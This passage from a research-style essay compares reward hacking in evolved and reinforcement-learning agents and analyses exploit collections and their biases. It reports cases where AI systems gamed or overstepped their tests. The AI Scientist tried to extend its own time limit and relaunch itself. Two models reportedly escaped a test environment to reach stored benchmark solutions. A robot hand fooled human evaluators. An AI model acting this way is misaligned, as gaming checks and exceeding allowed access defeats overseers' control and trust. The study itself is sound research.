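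After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters from boxes. Another 75 million games later, the seekers had learned to climb in with ramps, and the hiders soon dragged the ramps to the edge of the play area and locked them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total, the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter.

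Box surfing worked because agents moved by applying a force to themselves, even when they were not on the ground. An agent standing on a box could grab it and push itself forward, moving the box with it. The researchers left this in and counted it as one of six stages of strategy. The hiders partly countered it by learning to lock every box before building their shelter, but their reward continued to fall, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock all the boxes.

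Other exploits depended on how MuJoCo handles contact between objects. Hiders pushed ramps into the corner of the play area at the right angle to send them through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers could launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp. OpenAI's description of these tricks also appears in *Specification Gaming Examples*, the list of cases behind Krakovna and colleagues' overview. OpenAI acknowledged in its post on the project that it had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

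Baker and colleagues also varied the training settings, and these experiments are better evidence of what makes an exploit likely than the anecdotes are. With the default batch size of 64,000 chunks of experience per update, the agents reached the ramp-defense stage in about 132 million games. With batches of 16,000 or 8,000, training never succeeded. When the network that predicted future reward received only what the agents observed, the agents did not get past using ramps with the same amount of computing. Without walls and rooms, the agents reached at most four of the six stages, so box surfing did not appear.

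All these versions used PPO and the same physics. A laboratory that had chosen smaller batches or an open field would not have observed box surfing. Because results vary this much within one method, it is risky to attribute an exploit to the choice between gradients and evolution.

In another variant, the seekers earned reward for collecting food and the hiders lost the same amount. Baker and colleagues expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and shut them in with boxes during the preparation phase, when the seekers could not move. The researchers tried several penalties for hiders that went close to the wall, but a similar tactic emerged each time. The penalties only delayed it, from about 35 billion samples of experience without a penalty to 70 billion with a penalty after the preparation phase and 140 billion with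 a penalty throughout. The team welcomed the tactic as a surprising example of cooperation, though a designer who needed forts would have called it an exploit.

### People and learned models as judges

Some goals are easier to recognize than to express as a formula. For such goals, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) proposes learning the reward from people. The agent starts by acting at random. From time to time, a person watches two short clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns to predict these choices, and the agent trains on the predicted reward.

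In one task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object. The evaluators saw the scene from a single viewpoint, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The developers, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, said they dealt with the problem by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

Evaluators more often chose clips that looked like a grasp, and training pushed the agent toward the behavior in those clips. As with Ofria's organisms, this required no intent to deceive.

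Krakovna and colleagues distinguish errors in human feedback from a reward model's errors in generalizing to new situations. The hand exploited an error in the feedback. More comparisons from the same camera would probably have confirmed the mistake, so the developers had to change what people could see. Errors of generalization are easier to correct with more feedback. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes several from Atari games. In Hero, a reward model gave reward for shots that narrowly missed a spider, and in Montezuma's Revenge it rewarded a movement that seemed to lead to grabbing a key but did not.

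In a more extreme case, Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The language model steered every story toward a wedding party. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model broke off a story and started an unrelated one about a wedding. Christiano's explanation, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, is that a weak judge of sentiment is probably much more confident that weddings are positive than that other happy events are. A wedding was therefore the highest-scoring continuation however the story began.

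### Coils in a fusion reactor

A tokamak is a fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. In a project published in 2022, DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils. Physicists had spent years refining conventional controllers for this job, and they were amazed when the first successful agent kept the plasma stable for two seconds.

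Martin Riedmiller, who had also worked on the brick-stacking arm, explained in a 2023 interview that the agent stabilized the plasma with coils meant for a different purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. The physicists agreed that this was a new control strategy but asked the team never to use it again, because they feared something would break. According to Dharna and colleagues, the team then removed those coils from the agent's available actions and retrained it, and the new controller worked without the strain.

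Unlike the boat or the robot hand, this agent achieved the result its designers had asked for. The reward left out wear on the machine, which an engineer would have considered without being told. The team could have added a penalty for strain, but forbidding the coils was simpler and avoided having to decide how much strain to accept for a stable plasma. This kind of repair requires knowing which actions are dangerous. The physicists knew their machine well enough to recognize the problem, while Layzell's radios puzzled the people who had built the equipment.

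### Language models and their tests

Language models that write and run code can interfere directly with the programs that test them. The AI Scientist is a 2024 system in which language models propose machine-learning experiments, run them and write up the results. Each run had a two-hour limit. When one experiment took too long, the system tried to raise the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. In another run, the system edited a script so that it kept launching itself until it crashed. The developers told Dharna and colleagues that such attempts were easy to spot and patch.

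A post on the forum LessWrong, *Your AIs don't do what you want*, describes a more serious case from 2026. According to the post, two OpenAI models escaped from the test environment during an internal test of hacking skills and reached the benchmark's stored solutions. Some of the models' refusals had been reduced for the test.

These language models had already finished training, so no update changed their weights during the incidents. The boat, by contrast, earned reward for circling, and the update made circling more likely. Earlier reinforcement learning may have rewarded similar shortcuts, or a model with broad knowledge of code may try them simply because a limit or a locked answer keeps it from completing its task. Such incidents are good evidence that current models can exploit tests, but much weaker evidence that gradient training is the reason.

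### Bodies, simulators and rewards

The agents in the game and robot cases could not change their bodies. Popov's arm had six joints and three fingers, and the hide-and-seek players were spheres that could move, grab and lock things. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists an exception from 2018, an agent that could modify its body and that the list describes as a reinforcement learner. It developed extremely long legs, which let it reach the goal by falling forward. The freedom to change the body may therefore explain falling towers better than evolution does.

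Researchers in this field also relied more on software that many other people had used. MuJoCo was a standard simulator, and CoastRunners and StarCraft II were finished games. Most of the faults were in the parts that researchers had added or adapted, such as the measuring point on the brick, the reward for damage, and the boundary where the built-in AI took over. Standard software still had bugs, such as the one that let ramps go through walls. *Specification Gaming Examples* also mentions a simulated runner in MuJoCo that was trained to go fast and ended up causing an overflow error, much like Feldt's aircraft brakes. But Sims and Ofria had to find the faults in their own simulators and tests, and that alone could have led to a longer list of physics bugs for evolution.

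Sims's creatures received one score for a ten-second trial, whereas most of these agents received a reward at every step and learned to maximize the total. An agent could therefore accumulate a large total by repeating or prolonging a behaviour that earned a small reward. The boat's laps, the regrown shields and the arm's continued grip on the brick all exploited this. Dharna and colleagues describe similar trouble with intermediate rewards in the games NetHack and Minecraft. Evolutionary experiments can also use shaping, as when Layzell rewarded amplitude for the same reason that Popov rewarded grasping.

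The clearest new element in the gradient-trained cases is the learned reward model. In the evolutionary cases, formulas, simulators and test programs supplied the scores. An evolutionary search can use a reward model just as easily, since it needs only a number for each candidate. The robot hand and wedding story cases may therefore have more to do with when researchers began training reward models than with how the agents learned from them.

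## What the published collections can show about frequency

Three published collections contain most of the well-known exploits, but they cannot show how often evolution or reinforcement learning produces exploits, mainly because of how people compiled them. They do show a difference in the kinds of exploits reported. In the largest collection, most entries about evolved agents involve environment bugs, while most entries about reinforcement learning involve flawed objectives.

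### How researchers compiled the collections

Lehman and colleagues sent a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they called a "greatest hits" collection, which appeared online in 2018 and in a journal in 2020. Two of its four categories cover solutions that exceeded expectations or resembled something in nature, so not all of the 32 are exploits. Everyone who co-wrote a chosen submission became a co-author of the paper, which gave researchers a professional reason to send in a good story.

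In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, merged several lists compiled by other people into a spreadsheet of 30 entries, *Specification Gaming Examples*, and invited readers to submit more through an online form. Readers submitted another 20, and by April 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had about 60. Krakovna edited the summaries and left out behaviour that was surprising but did not game a specification. She relied on others to find the cases, and when the list had 50 entries she estimated that she had spent about ten hours on it.

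Krakovna used the list partly for persuasion. People who hear about a single exploit often reply that the designer could just close the loophole, and she found that 50 examples made this reply less convincing. A list can persuade people in this way without being a representative sample. A copy stored in April 2024 has 62 entries, and the newest describes work from 2021, so the list had almost stopped growing.

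Dharna and colleagues, whose collection appeared in August 2026, asked for stories about any type of AI that had surprised its creators, especially in ways that might be unsafe. They posted the call on social media and approached researchers directly, including some who had told them a story at a conference. Of their 26 anecdotes, 16 are new or contain new details, and 10 come from interviews, posts and papers. They credited contributors by name but did not make them co-authors, because co-authorship had caused many difficulties in the earlier project.

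Six of the 26 anecdotes, such as those about superhuman play in Go and poker, describe no exploit. Of the other 20, 11 involve reinforcement learning and five involve evolutionary search, three of them in systems that search for prompts, puzzles or programs. One comes from the hybrid method PPGA, and three fit neither group. Lehman and colleagues' collection is entirely about evolution. The mix of optimizers in each collection largely reflects whom the organizers asked.

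### Counting entries by optimizer and cause

Krakovna's spreadsheet is the best of the three for a count because it is the largest and covers both kinds of optimizer. It has columns for the title, description, authors and sources, but none for the optimizer, the cause or the number of runs, so the optimizer has to be inferred from the wording. In the count below, an entry is classed as evolved if its title, description or source refers to evolution or a genetic algorithm, and as reinforcement learning if it describes an agent that learned from rewards.

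Seven entries fit neither description. Three are about PlayFun, a program that searches for good sequences of button presses in old video games, and two are about Eurisko, a game-playing program from the early 1980s. The other two are about an image-translation network and a video game in which a networking fault apparently gave computer-controlled ships excessively powerful weapons.

The evolved and reinforcement learning entries are then sorted by cause into environment bugs and objective flaws. An entry is classed as doubtful if it fits both descriptions or if the designer's intent is unclear.

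| Optimizer, judged from the list's wording | Environment bug | Objective flaw | Doubtful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 16 | 4 | 5 | 25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 9 | 18 | 3 | 30 |
| Neither | not sorted | not sorted | not sorted | 7 |

Evolution and reinforcement learning have nearly the same number of entries, but the causes differ sharply. Environment bugs make up 80% of the evolved entries and 33% of the reinforcement learning entries, leaving out the doubtful cases.

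The doubtful evolved cases are:

- the carbon atoms that ended up on one point
- the radio
- a circuit that needed a disconnected logic gate to work
- a walking robot that was supposed to carry a ball on its back and lodged it in a leg joint
- a simulated species that bred young in order to eat them.

The doubtful reinforcement learning cases are:

- a footballer that kicked the ball out of play to get a clear shot at goal
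- a Go program that passed forever
- a key that reappeared in the game Montezuma's Revenge, possibly by design.

Even if all eight of these cases counted against the pattern, bugs would still make up 64% of the evolved entries and 40% of the others.

Someone else might also sort some of the apparently clear cases differently. Dharna and colleagues admit that their sorting can depend on how the researchers repaired the fault. They classify the StarCraft agents' escape to the built-in AI as a weakness of the environment because the developers fixed it by changing the environment. If the developers had instead penalized the agents for escaping, the same behaviour would have been classified under flawed rewards. A field that usually repairs its simulators could therefore appear to have more bugs than a field that usually adjusts its rewards.

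### Entries under the wrong optimizer

One entry is clearly in the wrong row of the table. In *World Models*, a 2018 project by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a neural network learned to imitate the video game Doom, and an agent trained inside the imitation. The agent found movements that stopped the imitation's monsters from shooting fireballs, a trick that would not have worked in the real game. The spreadsheet quotes the developers' description of an "agent" with an "adversarial policy", which sounds like reinforcement learning. But according to Dharna and colleagues, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the agent's controller with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy.

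Moving this entry changes the totals to 26 entries for evolution and 29 for reinforcement learning. Because the fault was in the simulated game, the move also slightly strengthens the pattern, giving 17 bugs for evolution and eight for reinforcement learning.

This mistake matters less for its effect on the totals than as a warning that other entries may contain similar errors. Many entries give no more detail about training than this one, and the word "agent" suggests reinforcement learning to most readers. Finding any other errors would require checking every entry's original source.

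The labels are also too broad for a comparison of evolution with gradient-trained learners. The reinforcement learning row includes three projects from 1998 to 2004, which predate deep reinforcement learning, and agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. The evolved row includes two exploits that an evolution strategy found in the Atari game Q*bert, although Such and colleagues class evolution strategies with the gradient methods.

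People can drop the label altogether when they retell a story. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a survey called *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). Its early examples include a virtual body that exploited a simulator bug to slide instead of walking. This is probably the creature that Krakovna's list puts under evolution, but the survey presents it as an example of what machine learning models do. This hardly matters in a general survey of reward hacking, but someone who used the survey to count exploits by gradient-trained models would miscount.

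### Does the kind of task explain the pattern?

Evolution may look more prone to exploiting bugs only because people use it for different tasks. The next table divides the entries by task and keeps the list's original labels, so the *World Models* entry counts as reinforcement learning. Each cell gives the number of bugs, flaws and doubtful cases, in that order.

| Task | Evolution | Reinforcement learning |
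|---|---|---|
| Robots and simulated bodies | 7, 2, 1 | 4, 10, 0 |
| Video and board games | 3, 1, 0 | 4, 7, 3 |
| Everything else | 6, 1, 4 | 1, 1, 0 |

Eleven of the 25 evolved entries come from work outside robots and games, such as program repair, circuit design and artificial life, compared with only two of the 30 reinforcement learning entries. The broad kind of task does not explain why bugs make up a larger share of the evolved entries, because the pattern barely changes when entries outside robots and games are left out. Among the clear cases that remain, bugs account for ten of 13 evolved entries and eight of 25 reinforcement learning entries.

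Part of the difference comes from how the agents were scored. Six of the 18 objective flaws in reinforcement learning involve human judges, reward models or an image classifier used to determine whether a robot had reached its goal. None of the evolved entries involve any of these. Without those six, reinforcement learning has 12 flaws and nine bugs, which is much closer to an even split but still far from evolution's four flaws and 16 bugs.

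Evolving bodies does not explain the rest. The creatures of Sims, Krčah and Cheney account for five entries, three bugs and two flaws, and removing them would make the evolved entries lean even further toward bugs. Home-made simulators are a more plausible explanation, but a count cannot test this idea because the list doesn't record who wrote the software or how thoroughly anyone had tested it.

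The effects of the optimizer and the period are also hard to separate. Eighteen of the 25 evolved entries cite work from before 2016, compared with three of the 30 reinforcement learning entries. Standard simulators, shared benchmarks and learned rewards became more common in the later period. The later systems were also more capable, but it is unclear whether that would raise or lower the counts. MIRI reports mixed results on whether more capable models hack rewards more often.

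The number of exploits in an entry is also arbitrary. Sims's creatures have three rows in the spreadsheet, one for each exploit, while OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents have one row that describes four. Giving those agents four rows would raise the reinforcement learning total from 30 to 33 and the number of bugs among them from nine to 11, with endless running as another doubtful case. That would weaken the pattern a little.

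The difference between 16 bugs and four flaws in one group and nine bugs and 18 flaws in the other would easily pass an ordinary significance test, which assumes that the entries are independent and randomly sampled. Neither assumption is close to true here, so the pattern describes the list well but is weaker evidence about evolution and reinforcement learning themselves.

### How the collections copy one another

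The three collections share many of the same cases, so they don't offer independent support for one another. Fourteen of the 25 evolved entries in Krakovna's list come from Lehman and colleagues. A fifteenth, about a bug in Q*bert, also appears in their collection but reached the list through another contributor. Without those 14 entries, the list would have 11 evolved cases and 30 from reinforcement learning, so its nearly even split depends on one successful call for anecdotes.

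The preference for bugs depends less on it. The 14 entries consist of ten bugs, three flaws and one doubtful case. Bugs also outnumber flaws in the remaining 11, with six bugs, one flaw and four doubtful cases, though there are very few of these entries.

At least six of Dharna and colleagues' 26 anecdotes were already in Krakovna's list, including the boat race, the hide-and-seek agents and the evolved radio. Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune helped to organize both collections of anecdotes, and Krakovna co-authored the newer one. This overlap probably made the stories more accurate, since Dharna and colleagues obtained new details and corrected some accounts. But finding the same exploit in both collections and Krakovna's list is not evidence that it is common.

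The evidence also varies in quality. One entry, about an evolved image classifier that inferred the correct labels from where files sat on a hard drive, comes from a comment on the website Hacker News. Another, about a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards because it had no bumper sensors at the back, comes from a post on Twitter. Both accounts may well be true, but each counts as one entry, the same as a carefully documented experiment.

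### What researchers report

Exploits usually appear while researchers are setting up an experiment. The researchers notice the problem, change the score or simulator, and publish the version that works. Lehman argued in 2019 that evolutionary researchers often leave these failures out of their papers because they see them as their own setup mistakes. He concluded that people may underestimate how common and important reward hacking is in evolutionary computation. Lehman and colleagues add that surprise is subjective and fits poorly into the objective style of a scientific paper.

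Reinforcement learning researchers also tend to leave such incidents unreported. Before the developers of the StarCraft benchmark released it in 2019, their agents had learned to farm shields and hand control to the built-in AI. The developers described both incidents only after someone asked seven years later, and Dharna and colleagues listed them as new in 2026.

The requests for examples differed in timing and audience. Evolutionary researchers received a dedicated call for the 2018 collection, with co-authorship for those whose stories were included. Reinforcement learning researchers received no comparable call until the one by Dharna and colleagues. However, Krakovna's form was popular among people interested in AI safety, who may have been more familiar with reinforcement learning. The earlier call favours evolution in the count and the form's audience favours reinforcement learning,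 but nobody has measured either effect.

Shared benchmarks create another difference. If 50 laboratories each write their own simulator, each may have a different bug to report. If they all use the same simulator, its first users may find a bug that the developers then fix. One entry in Krakovna's list, a robot arm that moved a block to its target by moving the table, comes from a bug report about a shared training environment. Later users of a repaired benchmark can train thousands of agents without seeing the exploit, even if their learning method would readily have found it.

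A widespread exploit can also produce no entry at all. In a 2021 competition based on the dungeon game NetHack, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points instead of trying to win. Dharna and colleagues mention this in the introduction to a chapter but do not include it among their 26 anecdotes, so a count of entries would give it less weight than one robot's odd behavior.

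An exploit in a benchmark can also go unnoticed for years. Another NetHack task asks an agent to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon. A 2024 method that used a language model's estimates of progress as a reward succeeded 40% of the time, far more often than earlier methods. The researchers found that the agent had eaten a hallucinogenic monster on the first level and waited until another monster happened to look like the Oracle, which the test counted as success. Earlier methods had never found this exploit, so a list compiled before 2024 would not have included it.

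Selecting for surprise also gives researchers less reason to report exploits of a kind they already expect. This may be one reason Krakovna's list almost stopped growing, though she or her contributors may simply have had less time for it.

### Why no rate follows

To estimate a rate, someone would need to know how many runs ended in an exploit and how many did not. The collections contain only a selection of the first group. The number of entries for one optimizer is roughly

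L = N · p · s · r

where N is the number of projects that used the optimizer, p is the share in which an exploit arose, s is the share of those exploits that researchers noticed, and r is the share of noticed exploits that reached the list. Only L is known, but the question is about p.

Suppose that evolution and reinforcement learning each have 1,000 projects, and an exploit arises in 100 of each. Researchers working on evolved agents notice 80 of their exploits and submit a quarter of these to a collection after a call for anecdotes. Reinforcement learning researchers notice 50 of theirs, and a tenth of these reach the collection. It would then contain 20 evolved entries and five from reinforcement learning. A reader might conclude that evolution is four times as prone to exploits, although the true rates are the same.

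If there were 10,000 reinforcement learning projects and nothing else changed, they would produce 50 entries, and reinforcement learning would appear more prone to exploits. The actual totals of 25 and 30 could also result from equal rates or from very different ones. If reinforcement learning had ten times as many projects, and researchers in both fields noticed and reported the same share of exploits, the totals would imply that evolution produced about eight times as many exploits per project. Nobody has published figures that would justify these assumptions or rule them out.

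Differences in reporting could also produce the difference in causes. Suppose each method led to 50 bugs and 50 objective flaws. If evolutionary researchers reported 32% of their bugs and 8% of their flaws, while reinforcement learning researchers reported 18% and 36%, the list would match the counts of clear cases in the first table. Reporting habits would have to differ a great deal to produce the whole difference by themselves. It seems more likely that reporting habits, learned rewards and less thoroughly tested simulators all contributed, but the list cannot show how much each did.

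Experts' impressions do not establish how often exploits occur either. Lehman writes that nearly everyone in evolutionary computation has seen an intuitive fitness function lead to undesirable behaviour. This is good evidence that exploits are a normal part of the work, but it concerns the share of researchers who have ever seen one, not the share of runs that end in one. If 1% of runs end in an exploit and the runs are independent, a researcher who carries out 500 of them has a 99.3% chance of seeing at least one. At a rate of 10%, the chance is practically 100%, so nearly everyone would have seen an exploit at either rate.

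Dharna and colleagues have set up a public repository for future anecdotes. It could be more useful for comparisons if contributors also gave the exact training method, the number of runs with and without the exploit, and whether anyone had already repaired the environment. Even then, researchers could calculate a rate only for the experiments in the repository, unless they also submitted experiments in which nothing went wrong.

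## Similar tasks given to both kinds of optimizer

Collections of exploits cannot show how often each kind of optimizer games its task, but giving different optimizers similar tasks might show whether the optimizer matters. Dharna and colleagues compare two pairs of examples. In the first, Sims's creatures grew tall and fell over, and a two-legged walker in a later reinforcement learning project grew long legs and also fell over. In the second, the evolutionary method MAP-Elites produced a six-legged robot that moved upside down, and a humanoid trained partly with PPO slid along on its hips. Dharna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is not specific to a particular optimization algorithm, because different methods keep producing similar exploits.

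That conclusion is probably right, but the pairs are weak evidence for it. The walker's training method was effectively an evolution strategy, and the humanoid's method combined policy gradients with the same kind of evolutionary search that produced the six-legged robot.

### Bodies that fell over

Ha (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning for Improving Agent Design*, let a learner change its body as well as its behaviour. The learner was a walker from a standard set of benchmark tasks that had to cross uneven ground within a time limit without falling over. One algorithm adjusted the lengths and widths of the walker's leg parts together with the weights of the network that controlled it.

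That algorithm was a version of REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992 and which underlies modern policy gradients. The familiar version draws actions at random. Ha's version, from the same 1992 paper, draws the whole list w at random, taking each number from a bell curve with its own mean μ and standard deviation σ. In every generation, 192 candidates attempted the task 16 times each. The algorithm then moved each mean in the direction

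(w − μ) / σ²

weighted by the candidate's average reward. Writing a candidate as w = μ + σε turns this expression into ε/σ, which is what Salimans and colleagues multiply by the score in their evolution strategy. The main difference is that the walker's algorithm also adjusts σ. Ha acknowledges the connection and notes that this part of Williams's paper is the basis of the later evolution strategy.

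Readers who count evolution strategies as gradient methods, as Such and colleagues do, might still treat Sims and Ha as a contrast between the two kinds of optimizer. But that comparison would provide no evidence about PPO or other methods that draw actions at random, which are what people usually mean by reinforcement learning.

The tall walker also appeared only when Ha removed the limits on its body. In the main experiments, each dimension could change by at most 75%. The walker learned to hop, using its legs as springs, and scored 359 on average, compared with 347 for the original body. All four leg widths shrank to the permitted minimum, and one leg part grew to 169% of its original length. Without limits, the search usually produced longer rear legs early in training, which let the body tumble further. Another way of scaling the limbs produced an extremely tall walker that fell over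 and landed at the exit. Ha used the same optimizer throughout, so these differences came from the range of permitted bodies.

Exploits of this kind may also be more common in evolutionary work because of how researchers choose their methods. The body is set at the start of an episode, so the learner can judge it only by the overall result. Ha notes that PPO works well with frequent rewards, while population-based methods have computational advantages when rewards are sparse. Researchers who want to vary bodies therefore have a reason to choose a population-based method, regardless of how prone it is to gaming the score.

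Ordinary reinforcement learning can also improve both the design and the controller. Schaff and colleagues, whom Ha cites, did this with one policy controlling many designs. Using their method with Sims's original score, with no limit on height, would make a much better comparison than the existing pair.

### Robots that kept their feet off the ground

The hip-sliding humanoid came from PPGA, a system that Batra, Fontaine and colleagues designed to find many ways of walking (*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). PPGA tries to fill each cell of a grid with a fast policy. The cell's position gives the share of time that each foot touches the ground.

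PPGA works outward from one current policy. PPO estimates three directions in which to move that policy's weights. One makes the humanoid faster, and the other two make its left and right feet touch the ground more. PPGA then creates new policies by mixing these directions in random proportions:

change in weights = c₀∇f + c₁∇m₁ + c₂∇m₂

Here f is the reward for moving fast, m₁ and m₂ are the contact shares of the two feet, and the c's are random numbers. A negative c₁, for example, gives a policy that keeps the left foot off the ground more. PPGA tests the new policies and stores those that improve the grid. An evolution strategy called xNES then shifts the distribution of the c's toward the values that improved the grid most. A policy that reaches an empty cell only has to beat a minimum score, so the search favours new styles of movement.

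The humanoid benchmark normally ends an episode when the torso drops below a set height. The developers told Dharna and colleagues that they removed this rule to see what PPGA would find. They had assumed that no policy could fill the cell in which neither foot touches the ground. The humanoid immediately fell over and pushed itself forward with its hips, keeping its torso and hands in the air and its feet almost entirely off the ground.

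The six-legged robot came from a 2015 project by Antoine Cully and colleagues. MAP-Elites also fills a grid, and it keeps a strange gait until it finds a better one for the same cell. Plain PPO has no grid, so it would converge on hip-sliding only if sliding earned more reward than walking. The grid is therefore a more likely common cause than any general similarity between evolution and policy gradients.

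Dharna and colleagues describe PPGA as based on novelty search, an evolutionary method that rewards behaviour for being new rather than successful. Batra and colleagues start from CMA-MAEGA, a quality-diversity algorithm in which speed counts as well as novelty. In both descriptions, an evolutionary method determines which behaviours the system tries and keeps.

Whether the slide was an exploit is also debatable. The developers had asked for every combination of foot contact, including none, and had deliberately removed the rule that would have ended the episode. The result surprised them, but it did not clearly violate anything they intended. The falling towers clearly did violate Sims's intention, because he wanted creatures that walked.

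### What a matching pair can establish

Even a closely matched pair would show only that both methods can produce an exploit. A rare exploit is likely to turn up at least once in enough runs, so one method might still produce it far more often than the other. People looking for such pairs are also unlikely to hear about cases in which only one optimizer found the exploit.

Sims's falling creatures and the circling boat in CoastRunners are enough to show that reward hacking is not specific to one algorithm, even though their tasks differ. An exploit that recurs across optimizers is probably easy to reach. Any body that can grow tall can easily gain speed by falling, for example, so most competent searches over bodies should find that exploit. This makes it a poor test of differences between optimizers, and exploits that only some searches find are more informative.

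### Two exploits in Q*bert

In the Atari game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms, changing their colour and avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with a basic evolution strategy from the 1970s. Each round began with 798 noisy copies of a network with about 1.7 million weights. Every copy played one episode, and the algorithm used only the best 50 to update the network:

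θ(new) = θ + σ · Σ wⱼεⱼ

Here εⱼ is the noise in the copy ranked jth, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1 and are larger for better ranks. The algorithm moves to a weighted average of the best copies, while the version by Salimans and colleagues uses the scores of all the copies.

In one exploit, the agent collected some points at the start, then stopped trying to complete the level and waited for an enemy to come close. It then jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed it and died. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy brought enough points to earn a new one, so it could keep repeating the trick. The game worked as its rules specify, so for anyone who wanted an agent that clears levels, the flaw is in the objective.

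The other exploit used a bug in the game. The agent completed the first level and then hopped between platforms, seemingly at random. Instead of moving on to the next level, the game made the platforms blink and awarded points very quickly. The score neared one million before the episode reached its time limit. The researchers did not know why this happened.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three training runs per game with these settings, each on 400 processors for ten hours, and tested every final network in 30 games with slightly different openings. The average Q*bert scores were 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. Only the highest average is large enough to include a score from the million-point bug, so apparently only one of the three runs found it. That network still scored low in 22 of its 30 test games, and eight scores near a million would account for almost all of its average. The researchers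 do not report how many runs learned to bait the enemy.

They also gave Q*bert to their own implementation of Salimans and colleagues' evolution strategy, with the same network and computing time. Its three runs averaged 12,775, 5,075 and 4,300, so none appears to have found the million-point bug. This is weak evidence that the methods differ, because if both were equally likely to find the bug and one of the six runs found it, that run would have an even chance of coming from the basic method.

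Computing time may have mattered more. The researchers also saved each network after at most a fifth of the training time. At that point, none of the basic method's runs averaged more than 8,000 on Q*bert. If the researchers had stopped there, they would have reported no sign of the bug.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues called their highest scores unprecedented, which implies that they knew of no reinforcement learner that had reached them by early 2018. But they did not train a reinforcement learner on Q*bert, and their training setup made the exploits easier to learn. Their episodes continued after the agent lost a life so that it could learn strategies spanning several lives. If an episode ended with the first lost life, jumping off the pyramid would never earn the points that a new life brings.

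They also used the full game score, whereas some reinforcement learning experiments clip rewards, for example by counting every gain as 1 regardless of its size. Clipping would make killing an enemy worth no more than a much smaller gain, so a learner trained with clipped rewards could easily miss the baiting trick, even if its method of updating the weights would otherwise have favoured it.

Breakout allows a closer comparison of the two kinds of optimizer than either pair of robots. The best evolved agent opened a hole at one side of the wall and sent the ball through it, much as the best reinforcement learning agents do. Most people would call this skill, and it suggests that both kinds of optimizer can find the same effective strategy in a game. It is little evidence of how often each finds the strategy, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues got reasonable results on Breakout with only a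 few settings.

### A simulator learned from Doom

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built their imitation of Doom from 10,000 recorded episodes of an agent moving randomly in a scenario where monsters throw fireballs. One network learned to compress each frame into a short code. Another learned to predict the next code and whether the agent would die. Together the networks could replace the game, and CMA-ES evolved a small controller with 1,088 weights entirely inside this imitation. The score was the number of time steps the agent survived, up to 2,100.

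Besides keeping the monsters from firing, the controller in early experiments learned movements that made a fireball disappear as it began to form.

The controller received the internal state of the network that predicted the future, an advantage Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The predictions were also least reliable in situations unlike the recorded ones, so the controller could gain by steering toward such situations.

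A setting called temperature controlled the randomness of the predictions. The researchers trained controllers at five temperatures and then tested them in 100 episodes of the real game. The table gives average survival times.

| Temperature | Steps survived in the imitation | Steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
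| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Few case reports measure the gap between a proxy score and a true score this clearly. At the lowest temperature, the controller scored almost perfectly in the imitation but did slightly worse in the real game than random movement, which survived for 210 steps. At a temperature of 1.15, fireballs moved less predictably in the imitation than in Doom, and the controller did better in the real game than in the imitation. CMA-ES trained the controller in every case, so the difference came from the simulator.

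Exploitation explains only part of the gap. At a temperature of 0.10, the imitation got stuck predicting monsters that never shot fireballs, whatever the agent did, so the controller could survive without a trick and had no opportunity to learn to dodge.

Ha and Schmidhuber did not train a controller by policy gradient in the same learned simulator, so the comparison with gradient-based learners is indirect. They suggest that exploitable errors may explain why many earlier researchers learned a simulator but did not use it to replace the real environment. They say that PILCO, a method that accounts for uncertainty in its model's predictions, reduces the problem but does not fully solve it. They also cite a 2017 project that trained a policy with a learned model but then had to fine-tune the policy with ordinary reinforcement learning in the real environment. These remarks suggest that learned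 simulators cause trouble for other kinds of optimizer too, but Ha and Schmidhuber give no exploit rate for any of them.

A gradient-based learner could in principle exploit a neural-network simulator better than CMA-ES can, because the simulator is differentiable. Backpropagation can calculate how each action affects the predicted reward, while CMA-ES has to find the simulator's errors by testing noisy copies of the controller. Schmidhuber's *Making the World Differentiable* proposed training controllers with neural models of the world as early as 1990.

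### Reinforcement learners that differ from one another

If exploits vary greatly among reinforcement learners, one example is weak evidence about the whole family. The agent that faked meeting the Oracle in NetHack, for instance, used a loophole that earlier learners had missed. Martin Klissarov and colleagues had trained it with Motif, a method in which the reward comes from a language model's judgments of progress.

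According to Dharna and colleagues, the developers speculated that Motif's reward led the agent to explore more deeply and so reach rarer parts of the game. If so, what the agent tried mattered more than how it updated its weights. Someone who had compared evolution with those earlier learners might have concluded that reinforcement learners would not exploit the loophole.

A Minecraft project that OpenAI published in 2022 comes closer to a controlled comparison. The researchers first trained a network to imitate people in many online gameplay videos, then used reinforcement learning to teach it tasks such as obtaining a diamond. The network also received reward for obtaining the items needed along the way.

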